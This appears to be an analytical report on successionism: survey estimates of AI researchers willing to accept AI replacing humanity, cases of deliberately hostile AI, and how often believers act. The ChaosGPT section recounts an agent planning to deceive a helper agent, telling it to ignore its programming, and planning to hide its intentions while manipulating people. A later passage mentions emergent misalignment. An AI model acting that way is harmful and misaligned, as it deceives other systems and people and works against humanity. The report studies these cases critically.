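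Surveys of the American public have the same gap. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes a 2023 survey in which 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". The survey also repeated a YouGov poll question on how concerned people were that AI might end the human race. Someone who answers "not at all concerned" may think it won't happen, or may not care if it does.

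### Estimates from conversation

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley who co-founded a healthcare start-up, gives the most direct estimate. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he writes that a surprising number of people he has met seem "okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals". Based on talks with hundreds of colleagues, he thinks they make up more than 1% of AI developers, and "maybe as high as 10%". He says many have told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. If his range applied to the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts contacted, 200 to 2,000 of them would be in this group.

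Critch's category differs from ours. By successionism he means foreseeing that AI will drive humanity extinct within our lifetimes, and accepting that. He lists several attitudes that lead there, including selfishness, short-sightedness, hatred of humanity, love for an AI partner and a habit of thinking of AIs as our children. An executive who would knowingly risk everyone's life for a bonus could therefore count, even with no opinion about who should inherit the world, but someone content for AI to replace people in ten thousand years would not. His figure could be too high or too low for our purposes. He also predicts that between 1% and 10% of all humans will come to tolerate an economy that does without people. The numbers are similar, but this is a forecast about the public, not an estimate of what AI developers think now.

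It also matters who talks to Critch. He has worked on the risk of AI catastrophe since 2012, and he put humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15%. Colleagues with opinions on extinction are probably more likely to share them with him than with a researcher who works on something else. A survey of one self-selected audience can give an answer far from the field's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted one of the AI Impacts questions. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the AI researchers. Part of the difference may come from changes to the question and from the two years or more between the surveys, but much of it is probably due to who chose to attend.

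*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, attributes more specific estimates to Critch. It reports his view that about 5% of AI professionals accept extinction because AIs will be fitter for survival, and about 10% accept it because AIs will be morally superior. The total is 15% if the groups don't overlap, which is above the highest figure in his 2024 post, or 10% if the second group includes everyone in the first, which matches that figure. He may have changed his mind, or he may never have meant the two numbers to be added. Both are rough guesses.

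The commentary also claims that a large fraction of people in AI development hold or lean towards total utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise the total wellbeing of all sentient beings. If AIs could be far happier than people, the theory might favour replacing people with them. But the commentary's evidence is mostly about company leaders' links to effective altruism, and it concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction. We also can't count successionists by counting utilitarians, because a utilitarian may doubt that AIs are conscious, or may reject that conclusion if it means killing everybody.

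Teslo, by contrast, doubts that successionism is "a popular or common position", though she has overheard people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place. She found a different view "alarmingly common": handoverism, the hope that an aligned AI will run things for our benefit. She had lived in the city for three weeks, so this too is one person's impression. A survey that asked whether humanity should hand over control to AI would get yes answers from both groups. If handoverists are as common as she thinks, they might account for nearly all of those answers.

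### Why 5% might mean 1%

Suppose someone runs the missing poll, asking 1,000 researchers whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, and 5% say yes. Some of those 50 won't hold the view, so the result wouldn't show that one researcher in twenty is a successionist.

Some respondents will be joking, and others will have clicked the wrong button. A larger number may have understood the question differently and not meant that AI should be allowed to kill everyone. They might have been thinking of AI replacing people at work, or of our descendants slowly turning into machines over a million years, with nobody harmed.

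Let *s* be the true share of successionists, *f* the share of everyone else who say yes anyway, and *m* the share of successionists who say no. The share of people who say yes is then

*y* = *s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f*

and we can rearrange this to find the true share:

*s* = (*y* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

Epidemiologists' method of correcting for imperfect medical tests also works for surveys. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 researchers say yes. Suppose also that 4% of non-successionists say yes by mistake or in jest, and 10% of successionists say no. The true share of successionists is then (0.05 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.04), or about 1.2%. That is about 12 of the 1,000 researchers, and 10 or 11 of them say yes. About 40 of the other 988 also say yes, so nearly four in five yes answers are false.

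The true share is about 4.5% if 1% of non-successionists say yes by mistake, but zero if 5% do. A small change in how careless or playful people are therefore determines whether the poll has found a minority or nothing at all. Such errors matter much more for a rare opinion, because far more people don't hold it and could say yes by mistake. If 60% of people said yes, the same 4-point difference in false yeses would barely affect the conclusion.

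Asking more people wouldn't remove the error caused by jokers, because they would make up the same share of a larger sample. It would only reduce the error from chance, which could move the 5% up or down by about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 respondents and about 0.4 with 10,000.

We don't know how common false yeses would be, but existing surveys suggest that the rate would not be tiny. In the UCL survey, 1.5% of answers did not meaningfully address the question. One person, asked what worried them most about AI, wrote "No." Karanam's team could put such answers in a separate category, but on a yes-or-no question a careless yes looks the same as a sincere one.

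The American survey offers a better clue. In it, 47.9% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2% agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". The two figures add up to 105.1%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 5.1% must have agreed with both, and the real overlap was probably larger. A few may have had a consistent story in mind, such as a government that keeps control of its AI and uses it to kill everyone. Others were probably agreeing with whatever they read. AI researchers may answer more carefully than the public, particularly about AI, but a false-yes rate of 4% among them seems plausible.

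Low response rates can also distort the results. AI Impacts says that 15% of the people it contacted took part in 2023, compared with 4% for the UCL survey. It argues that this did little harm to its main result, because the median answer would still have been 5% even if the least worried 5% of respondents had left early and a further 5% had skipped the second extinction question. That argument works for a median, which depends on the people in the middle, but the same losses could remove a 3% minority entirely. Equally, if successionists were twice as likely to respond as their colleagues, a true share of 1% would show up as about 2%, even if nobody answered as a joke.

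### People who would rather not say

Successionists also have reasons to keep quiet. Druggan says he lost his job over his posts, and the guests at Faggella's symposium did not want Samuel to name them. AI Frontiers suggests that AI companies want to avoid bad publicity, so employees who think AI should win out because it is fitter may hide that view in public and possibly at work. It argues that utilitarians can speak more freely because concern for wellbeing sounds kind.

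Critch's experience suggests that the secrecy has limits, since people told him their views in conversation even though those views alarmed him. A survey from an unfamiliar organisation might get less candid answers than a trusted colleague would, or more candid ones if respondents believe it is anonymous. A lab employee would have good reason to doubt its anonymity, especially if the form asks for an employer, job title and country.

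In the formula, hiding means a larger *m*. The table gives the true share of successionists if 5% of respondents say yes.

| False yeses among other people | 10% of successionists hide it | 50% hide it | 80% hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 8.2% | 21.1% |
| 3% | 2.3% | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| 4% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 6.3% |

The same poll result is consistent with one researcher in 86 holding the view and with more than one in five holding it. The higher figure seems unlikely to me for the whole field, because four in five successionists would have to lie to an anonymous survey while hardly anyone else made a mistake. It may be less unlikely inside a company where people have seen a colleague leave over the subject, and their opinions matter most here.

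Survey researchers can protect people whose honest answers might embarrass them by having each respondent toss a coin in private. The respondent says yes if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is sincere, but the researcher can still estimate the share of people who hold the view. If 3% hold it, about 51.5% should say yes, which is half of everyone plus half of the 3%.

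The coin adds so much noise that the researcher would need about 40,000 answers to measure that 3% to within one percentage point. That is twice the number of people AI Impacts wrote to, most of whom didn't reply. If people rolled a die instead and automatically said yes only on a one, the researcher would need about 8,600 answers, still three times as many as AI Impacts got. But each yes would then reveal more about the person's real answer, and with either method people could still answer as a joke.

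## Has anyone tried to build a hostile AI on purpose?

No serious attempt to build an AI that would harm or displace humanity is publicly known. People have told existing AIs to destroy the human race, though, and published the results. The best-documented case is ChaosGPT, which an anonymous programmer launched in April 2023. The closest later examples are the anti-human manifestos that appeared in early 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Both look more like entertainment than serious attempts, although there is little evidence about motive.

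In discussing successionism, a hostile AI means one built to harm or displace people in general. This excludes autonomous weapons such as a drone that picks out enemy soldiers, though armies build these to harm somebody, so hostile AI already exists in the literal sense. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) treats the line between a malevolent AI and a slightly better weapon as an important research problem.

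### ChaosGPT

Auto-GPT is an open-source program that Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released on 30 March 2023. It keeps a language model working by itself, whereas an ordinary chatbot responds only when someone types. The user gives the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The program prompts the model for a plan, carries out a step of it, such as a web search, and sends the result back to the model to get the next step. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the intended use was to develop a business idea.

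Six days after the release, a YouTube channel posted a video of a modified version. Its five goals, according to Fox News, were to wipe out humanity, rule the world, spread chaos, control people through manipulation, and become immortal. The maker also gave it the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", as The Decoder reports, and ran it in "continuous mode", which keeps the program running until it reaches its goals. It could browse the web, read and write files, run code and start other GPT agents.

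The video runs for about 25 minutes, according to Futurism. The agent first planned to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article on the results, and work the weapons into a longer plan. Its search led it to the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT then started a helper agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model, to research weapons further. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then planned to deceive the helper and told it to ignore its programming. When this failed, ChaosGPT went back to Google.

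The agent also turned to Twitter. Its output laid out a plan to gain power by manipulating people and, The Decoder notes, to do so legally. In one early tweet, it asked what would happen if it got a Tsar Bomba. In another, it called humans among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence and promised to eliminate them. When Vice first reported on the project, these two tweets were its only effect on the world, and the account had 19 followers.

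A second video followed within a week. Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'* quotes the agent's conclusion that destroying humanity might require power and resources it did not have. The agent then turned to manipulation, the goal that looked most achievable. It planned to answer comments, gather supporters and hide its true intentions, but then tweeted that "the masses are easily swayed" with the hashtag "#Domination". By then the account had about 2,600 followers. Know Your Meme puts the first video at more than 119,000 views in a week. News coverage probably explains much of that growth, since Vice and the gaming site Dexerto had both covered ChaosGPT by 7 April.

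Accounts differ on which model the main agent used. The Decoder names GPT-3.5, accessed through OpenAI's paid service. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) connects the project with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the month before, and says it bypassed the AI's safety filters. The Decoder's account is more specific. It is also doubtful that the maker bypassed any filters. The helper kept refusing to research weapons, while the main agent, whose instructions cast it as a villain, carried on. If both ran on GPT-3.5, the role probably made the difference. A model playing a villain who searches Google for bombs gives its user little dangerous help.

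We know almost nothing about the maker, whom Vice calls only an anonymous programmer. The circumstances suggest the project was done for show. The maker filmed the agent, put it on YouTube under a comic-book name, and gave it a Twitter account that followed nobody except OpenAI. Someone who sincerely wanted everyone dead would have had little reason to advertise it or to run the agent through a company that could read every request. The maker might also have meant the project as a warning about what strangers would do with such tools, and the videos would look much the same. A user who shared the video on Auto-GPT's Discord server wrote "This is not funny", and Futurism found the experiment worrying because of the human motives behind it.

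ChaosGPT is therefore hard to place among the four kinds of conduct. If its maker was serious, it is an incompetent case of (a), building an AI meant to harm or displace people. If not, it is closer to (d), talk, in this case written by a language model. The maker did not train a model. ChaosGPT was a few lines of instructions to a model that OpenAI had built for other purposes, and OpenAI could have cut off its access.

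The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* gives the usual reason to take the episode seriously anyway. ChaosGPT lacked the intelligence and the means to do worse than tweet, but once somebody builds an AI that can cause severe harm, only one person has to ask it to. The newsletter calls this an example of the unilateralist's curse, the problem that when many people can each act alone, the outcome depends on whoever is most willing to act. If 20,000 people tried Auto-GPT in its first week and one in 10,000 of them would tell it to destroy humanity, the chance that at least one would do it is about 86%. So ChaosGPT's appearance within a week is no sign that the impulse is common, and it leaves open whether the people who have the impulse mean it.

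### The manifestos on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents are supposed to post. Within days, its agents were posting about their own consciousness, a religion based on lobsters and a planned language that humans could not follow. The post that alarmed people most was titled "AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE". Futurism reports that it described humans as a "plague" that "do not need to exist", and that the technology investor Bryan Johnson shared a screenshot and called it "terrifying". The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* names the author as an agent called "Evil".

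The agent's name is a clue to where the manifesto came from. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that the owner of a Moltbook agent writes plain-text files that set out its beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some owners specify much more than others. An agent named "Evil" that posts about purging humanity is roughly what we would expect if its owner had asked for a villain, though nobody has published its instructions. The site that carried the manifesto also carries obvious jokes, such as an agent's announcement that it was suing its owner over unpaid overtime and the lack of a "molt day" off.

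People wrote some of the posts themselves. Business Today (2026) reports MIT Technology Review's finding that a person pretending to be a bot wrote one of the most famous posts, a call for private spaces where humans couldn't watch. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes the same investigation, which described even the genuine bot posts as "more puppetry than autonomy". Fortune (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind the site's 1.5 million agents.

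*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to separate the agents that ran by themselves from those that people were prompting. Agents on the site normally wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, so they should post at regular intervals unless their owners keep stepping in. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length, and took a result below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was running on its schedule and a result above 1 as a sign that a person was prompting it. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1, with the rest in between.

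The first agent to post anti-human material scored 0.88, which is in the ambiguous range, so Li relied on what happened after a security breach took the site offline. When it came back, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Anti-human material fell from 0.43% of posts before the breach to 0.06% afterwards, the steepest fall among the study's six viral themes. Li concludes that the manifestos were probably human performances, and that most owners stopped once continuing took effort.

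The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the numbers make it look. All six themes declined, and a fashion for writing manifestos could have passed in a few days without any breach. The paper also contradicts itself about whether the human-run or the scheduled agents returned first after the shutdown. It puts the shutdown at 44 hours, but the start and end times it lists are almost 68 hours apart.

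Regular timing also doesn't rule out a human author. If an owner writes "you hate humanity" in an agent's files and leaves it running, the agent will post about hating humanity at regular intervals. Li's method would count that agent as autonomous, so it may understate how much of the hostility came from people.

Nobody has counted how many of the manifestos were jokes, and Li's method cannot do so, because it detects that a person was involved but not why. Li says the person might have been manipulating readers, testing an agent, collaborating with it or staging a piece of art. One group of posts has a fairly obvious motive. Li found 118 identical posts offering "Karma for Karma" under the slogan "No more humans", all from accounts with very irregular timing. Karma is the site's score for popular posts, so these accounts were using the slogan to ask for votes.

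In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Scott Alexander suggests asking whether agents' posts have real causes and effects, rather than whether the agents "really" mean them. If an agent complains that its owner makes it work on a cryptocurrency site, for example, we can check whether the site exists. The purge manifesto did have real effects, since it frightened people and made news, but none of the reports describes an agent or owner acting on it.

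### Sorting the cases by motive

ChaosGPT and the manifestos are among many examples of people making AIs behave badly, most of which have nothing to do with ending humanity. In 2022 the machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher trained a chatbot on 134.5 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan, which is notorious for racism and conspiracy theories. Fortune (2022) reports that he had it post on the same board, where it fooled many readers, and then added nine more bots that made 15,000 posts. He called it "the worst A.I. ever" in the title of his video. Unlike ChaosGPT's maker, Kilcher trained a model to be nasty, but as far as anyone can tell from the result, its purpose was to provoke and to demonstrate.

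Altered open-weight models are much more common. Companies train their models to refuse some requests, and users who can download a model can retrain it to refuse less. They may do this to write violent fiction, to avoid being lectured, or to commit a crime. The altered model has only the aims its user gives it, so it becomes a hostile AI only if the user gives it a hostile purpose. Such models matter for a future project like ChaosGPT, because a helper agent running on one might not reply that it was focused on peace.

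Criminals who use AI to write fraudulent emails or break into computers intend harm, but thieves need people to rob. Their tools are therefore not evidence of a wish to end humanity, however much damage the tools do.

Safety researchers train models to misbehave so that they can study how this happens and how to detect it. They have found, for example, that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it hostile in unrelated conversations, which they call emergent misalignment. A model can therefore express a wish to dominate humanity when the person who trained it intended nothing of the sort, so its hostile statements are poor evidence that its maker is hostile. Harmful actions aren't good evidence either, since in 2026 AI agents under test attacked real computer systems without anyone intending it.

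| Motive | What people make | Do they want humanity harmed or displaced? |
|---|---|---|
| Joke, spectacle or warning | ChaosGPT, and probably most Moltbook manifestos | Apparently not, but their makers are mostly unknown |
| Votes and attention | "No more humans" posts on Moltbook | No |
| Provocation | Kilcher's 4chan bots | No |
| Fewer refusals | Altered open-weight models | Rarely, if ever |
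| Crime | Tools for fraud and break-ins | No, they need victims |
| Military advantage | Autonomous weapons | No, only an enemy |
| Research | Models trained to misbehave in a laboratory | No |
| Ending or replacing humanity | A hostile AI in the sense used here | Yes, but there is no confirmed case |

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists eleven kinds of people and institutions that might build a malevolent AI on purpose, but deliberately leaves out design details that would help them. Most have goals that depend on people surviving. Armies and governments want dominance, companies want monopolies, and criminals want to avoid blame. The list also includes people who deny that AI is a risk and want to prove it, and unethical safety researchers who need a scare to justify their funding. Three of the eleven might accept a world without people: doomsday cults, depressed people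 who want to die by AI, and psychopaths who want a place in the history books.

The list does not include successionists, although Moravec had published his offer to help along the end of the human race 27 years earlier. The doomsday cultist comes closest, but he wants the world to end, whereas a successionist wants a better world without us in it. Perhaps Pistono and Yampolskiy thought of successionism as a philosophy and not a motive. They also called their list "very far from being comprehensive".

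*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes ChaosGPT and quotes Sutton and Schmidhuber on humanity's successors in its discussion of malicious people who could create rogue AIs. There is no known link between ChaosGPT and the two researchers. ChaosGPT's maker has not professed any view about whether AI deserves to inherit the world, and "attain immortality" is an odd goal to give a worthy successor. Sutton and Schmidhuber have not told any AI to destroy anyone. The paper also raises another possible motive, revenge by people who lose their livelihoods to automation. That group could become large without its members holding any opinion about the moral worth of machines.

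### Has any organisation announced the goal?

No organisation in the press reports and papers behind these cases has announced that it wants to build unaligned AGI. This finding is weak because the search was limited. It covered English-language coverage of ChaosGPT, journalism and research on Moltbook, and academic work on who might build a malicious AI. It did not include a separate search for such an organisation, or a check of company registers, code repositories, model-sharing sites and private forums. Press searches find people who wanted publicity, as ChaosGPT's maker evidently did, but could easily miss a small group with a web page and no press coverage.

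Still, we would expect a large organisation with that goal to be visible, because it would have to hire engineers, rent computers and raise money. But it would do better to describe the project as something else, since most investors would want to know what it was selling. A company that wanted to build an AI free to choose its own goals could truthfully advertise it as an agent that learns from experience, and sound like an ordinary start-up. Such a project is therefore unlikely to be announced openly, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that none exists.

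### What finding no project shows

The examples found so far were probably jokes, and there is no evidence of a serious project. How reassuring this is depends on how likely we would have been to see a serious project if people were willing to build one.

Let *p* be the probability, before looking, that willing builders exist. Let *q* be the chance of seeing no project even if they do exist. If there are no willing builders, we certainly see no project. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that willing builders exist after we have looked and found nothing:

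*p*′ = *pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose we start with a 50% probability that people willing to build a hostile AI exist. If building one is out of reach for nearly everyone, most willing people can't start, and we might see no project 95% of the time even if they exist. Seeing none then gives an updated probability, *p*′, of 0.475 / 0.975, or about 49%, which is almost no change. If building one were easy, willing people would often have tried, and some would have been caught or would have boasted. If we'd then see no project only 20% of the time, *p*′ is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%.

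The absence of known projects lowers our estimate by one percentage point if building such an AI is out of reach, and by 33 if it is easy. Someone who started at 90% would end at about 89.5% in the first case and 64% in the second. So anyone who treats this absence as strong evidence must also claim that such projects have been feasible.

ChaosGPT hardly changes the result. In the example above, there was an 86% chance that one of 20,000 users would run such a stunt as a joke. If sincere builders would raise the chance of seeing something like it to 95%, seeing it raises a 50% estimate that they exist to about 52%. But stunts make a later lack of apparent sincere attempts harder to interpret, because a sincere attempt with the same tools would probably have failed in the same way, and we would have taken it for a joke.

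Among 8 billion people, there is surely somebody willing to build a hostile AI, so a starting estimate of 50% that such a person exists is too low unless we mean people with some relevant skill. Asking how often willing people make an attempt is more useful than asking only whether they exist.

Statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper bound on the rate of something that has not happened yet. If the chance of an attempt is *r* in each person-year (one person for one year), the chance of no attempts in *n* person-years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so a higher rate would have produced at least one attempt more than 95% of the time. Zero attempts in 5,000 person-years, which might be 1,000 successionists over five years, gives an upper bound of 3/5,000, or 0.06% per person per year.

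That assumes we would notice every attempt. If we would notice only three in ten, the 5,000 person-years count as only 1,500, and the bound rises to 0.2% a year. For a group of 1,000 successionists, 0.06% a year allows up to six attempts in the next decade, and 0.2% allows up to 20.

The bound also assumes that everyone counted could have tried in every year counted. To estimate how often people deliberately crash helicopters, we wouldn't count the years of people who can't fly one, because they would have crashed none even if they all wanted to. Similarly, a successionist in 1995, or one today with neither a laboratory nor the money to train a large model, couldn't build AGI even if they wanted to. The table shows how quickly the bound weakens when only some of the 5,000 person-years belong to people with the means.

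| Share of the 5,000 person-years with the means to try | Upper bound if we notice every attempt | Upper bound if we notice three in ten |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06% a year | 0.2% a year |
| One in ten | 0.6% | 2% |
| One in a hundred | about 6% | about 19% |

In the bottom row, a successionist with the means could have nearly a one in five chance of making an attempt each year, and we could still easily have seen no attempts. Even that row may overstate the share of person-years with the means. For an AI able to displace humanity, that share has arguably been zero, since nobody has yet built such an AI for any purpose. In that case, the record puts no limit on the rate of attempts among people with the means.

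Hopeless attempts, by contrast, have been easy for years. Since April 2023, anyone with an OpenAI account and a free evening has been able to do what ChaosGPT's maker did, so all the time since then counts when estimating how often people make such attempts. Successionists haven't been publicly doing this, which is some evidence that few of them are eager enough to try something that won't work. But we should expect sensible people not to try it, whatever their aims. An engineer who wanted to replace humanity would know that a chatbot with a Twitter account wasn't going to do it, and would either wait for better tools or get a job where people were building them.

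## How often do people with comparable beliefs act on them?

How often people act on a belief depends on the belief and on what acting would take. Roughly four in ten professors who think it morally bad to eat mammals say they never eat them. Fewer than one in 500 American Muslims who call jihad a personal duty had any known link to terrorism over a three-year period. From the outside, a successionist who is waiting for better tools looks much like one who will never act, but groups in which researchers have counted both the believers and those who acted give a rough idea of how many might be waiting.

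### Refusing by letter and serving in person

The Stanford sociologist Richard LaPiere published the best-known early test in 1934. He had driven around the United States for two years with a Chinese couple, when prejudice against Chinese people was common, and only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants where they stopped had turned them away. Six months later he wrote to the same businesses to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no. At most one of those 118 had refused the couple in person, so fewer than 1% had acted in line with their answers.

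LaPiere's study has several flaws. He tried to stay out of the way by seeing to the luggage or sending the couple into restaurants ahead of him, but according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Case of the Invisible Experimenter(s)*, he was there for 84% of the first receptions, and he judged the quality of each welcome himself. The column argues that his presence made little difference, because the couple were treated much the same without him. Nearly half of the businesses never answered the letter, and the people who did may not have been the ones at the front desk. The letter also asked about an imagined stranger, whereas the clerk met a neatly dressed, smiling couple.

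*Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) argues that people have misread LaPiere's study as showing a gap between attitudes and behaviour. It defines a true attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and says the gap LaPiere found was between that tendency and what people wrote on a questionnaire. On this view, the owners may have had no strong wish to turn anyone away, and their letters were poor evidence of what they would do.

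The same could be true of an AI researcher who tells a journalist over drinks that human extinction would be all right. He is answering a general question about an imagined future. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, a plan for a review of research on extremism, says that an attitude predicts an act well only if it is specific to that act. Asking the researcher whether he would join a project next year to build an AI that replaces humanity would probably tell us more about what he would do.

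### From intending to acting

An intention is a stronger commitment than an opinion, but people often fail to carry out their intentions too. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between what people said they intended and what they later did, across 422 studies. Differences in intention therefore account for about 28% (0.53 squared) of the variation in behaviour.

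Experiments suggest a weaker effect than the correlation does. When researchers raised people's intentions by a medium-to-large amount, behaviour changed by only 0.36 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person in the group whose intentions were raised did better than about 64% of the comparison group, where no effect would give 50%. The correlation is probably higher because people often intend to do what they would have done anyway.

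Most of the gap between intention and action comes from people who mean to act and then don't, whom Sheeran and Webb call "inclined abstainers". Far fewer people act without having meant to. Hardly any known successionist has said they intend to displace humanity. Most accept or prefer replacement, so the rate at which people act on their intentions would overstate how many successionists will act.

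Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, find that strong intentions predict behaviour better, last longer, and are harder to change. Sheeran and Webb add that people are more likely to follow through when the action is easy, when they feel morally obliged to act, or when they expect to regret not acting. A successionist who believed that the future of consciousness depended on him would feel obliged to act and expect to regret not acting, but would not find the action easy.

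Making an intention public can make a person less likely to carry it out. This happens when the intention is part of who they want to be. Once other people notice it, the person already feels they have that identity. Applause at a symposium might have this effect on someone who wants to be a person who thinks on a cosmic scale, though nobody has tested it on successionists.

Long projects also give people more chances to stop, because they can forget, put things off, miss opportunities or neglect the preparation. Suppose that building a hostile AI takes ten steps, and that a person has an 80% chance of completing each step once they have reached it. Their chance of completing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Most of the studies behind these findings are about activities such as exercising, taking medicine and saving energy, which take much less time than building an AI and which hardly anyone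 would try to prevent.

### Professors who disapprove of eating meat

Like successionists, professional ethicists defend moral opinions in public, and sometimes these opinions make demands on them. To check whether ethicists live up to their opinions, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust ran a survey in 2009 that got answers from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reports that 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. Yet the ethicists did not clearly eat less meat. At their last evening meal, 37% of them had eaten a mammal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors.

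The professors' opinions were still related to what they ate. A blog post on the same survey, *Young Female Philosophers Must Feel Bad About All That Meat They Eat* (Schwitzgebel, 2010), reports that 78% of those who never ate mammals called eating them bad, compared with 32% of those who sometimes did. About 21% of all the professors said they ate no mammal meat. Together, these figures mean that roughly 39% of the professors who called it bad never ate it, compared with about 8% of those who didn't call it bad. Those who held the view were therefore about five times as likely to avoid mammal meat, although most of them still ate it at least sometimes. Some of the vegetarians may also have given up meat first and formed the opinion afterwards.

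Among the meat-eaters, Schwitzgebel found little or no link between believing that eating meat is somewhat bad and eating less of it. The belief seems to have changed people's diets either completely or hardly at all. If successionism works the same way, an engineer who mildly prefers that AI replace humanity will behave like any other engineer, and only a committed minority will behave differently.

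Schwitzgebel and Rust also combined 17 measures of everyday conduct, from voting to leaving rubbish behind at conferences. On average, ethicists broke the relevant norm 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one earlier study, ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries. Schwitzgebel and Rust warn that all of this research comes from their own group and that independent researchers have yet to confirm it. Much of it relies on self-reports, and 56% of the philosophers gave at least one suspicious answer in the survey.

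Avoiding meat is also easy. It is legal, it requires no skill or long preparation, and anyone who fails at one meal can try again at the next. If about four in ten believers manage it, we should expect a much smaller share to do something difficult, dangerous or illegal.

### Radical opinions and violent acts

Research on political violence covers beliefs that call for far more action. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko argue that radical opinion and radical action need separate models. Their *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017) criticises earlier models in which people move towards terrorism one stage at a time. In one of these, Fathali Moghaddam's "staircase", people start with a sense of injustice and go up through anger and moral justification to joining a terrorist group and killing civilians. Such models treat the move from opinion to action as just another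 stage, although most people with radical opinions never make it.

Their alternative has two pyramids, one for opinions and one for actions. The opinion pyramid starts with people who are neutral about a cause and rises to people who sympathise with radical action, then people who justify it, and finally people who think it their personal moral duty. The action pyramid starts with people who do nothing and rises to activists, who stay within the law, then radicals, who break it, and finally terrorists, who are ready to kill civilians. Someone can reach the top of either pyramid without passing through the levels below, and can be at the top of one and the bottom of the other. McCauley writes in ProSocial World (2023) that many people join a militant group for comradeship, status, revenge or escape from a bad life rather than for its ideas.

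For successionism, the top of the opinion pyramid would be the belief that one must personally help to replace humanity. Few of the quoted statements go that far. According to Truthdig, the philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that if we can make artificial creatures with better lives than ours, "we should engineer our extinction" to free resources for them. That is a claim about what humanity should do collectively, and someone can believe it without feeling a personal duty to act.

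Moskalenko and McCauley (2021) report in *QAnon* that about 3% of US Muslims in repeated polls agreed that jihad was a personal moral obligation. They put this at about 75,000 adults, although 3% of the 2.15 million they cite is 64,500. Fewer than 100 US Muslims had any known association with terrorism between 2016 and 2018, which is less than 0.13% of the first figure and less than 0.16% of the second.

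The share would be higher over a lifetime. If 100 new people acted every three years and the group stayed the same size, about 0.044% of its members would act each year, or 1.3% over 30 years. This is close to McCauley and Moskalenko's claim, in a summary by START, a US research centre on terrorism, that 99% of people with radical ideas never act.

The denominator is less certain than the numerator. One of the polls had only 211 respondents, so 3% would be about six people. Because of sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%, which would put the three-year rate between roughly 0.08% and 0.5%. "Jihad" can also mean a struggle to live well, so some who called it a duty may not have meant violence. If so, those who did mean violence were a smaller group and acted at a higher rate than calculated. Some of the people with links to terrorism may not have held the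 opinion, and leaving them out would lower the rate.

QAnon followers believe that a Satan-worshipping elite secretly controls governments and the media. In a December 2020 poll, 17% of US adults, or about 36 million people by Moskalenko and McCauley's estimate, agreed with a statement to that effect. By late February 2021, 56 QAnon followers had committed an ideologically motivated crime, including those who broke into the US Capitol that January. That is one for about every 640,000 people who agreed with the statement, roughly 1/850 of the rate for people who call jihad a duty.

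The two rates differ so much partly because the poll questions were of different kinds. The jihad question was about a duty to act, while the QAnon question was about whether a story was true, and many people may have agreed with it carelessly. Asking AI researchers whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity would be closer to the QAnon question, so applying the jihad rate to everyone who said yes would greatly overstate how many would act.

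| Group | How many hold the view | How many acted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors who call eating mammals bad | About 240 in the survey | Never eat mammals | About 39% |
| US Muslims who justify suicide attacks in defence of Islam | About 100,000 | Fewer than 1,000 count as security threats | Under 1% |
| US Muslims who call jihad a personal duty | About 75,000 | Fewer than 100 had links to terrorism in 2016–2018 | Under 0.14% |
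| US adults who share a central QAnon belief | About 36 million | 56 committed crimes | About 0.00016% |

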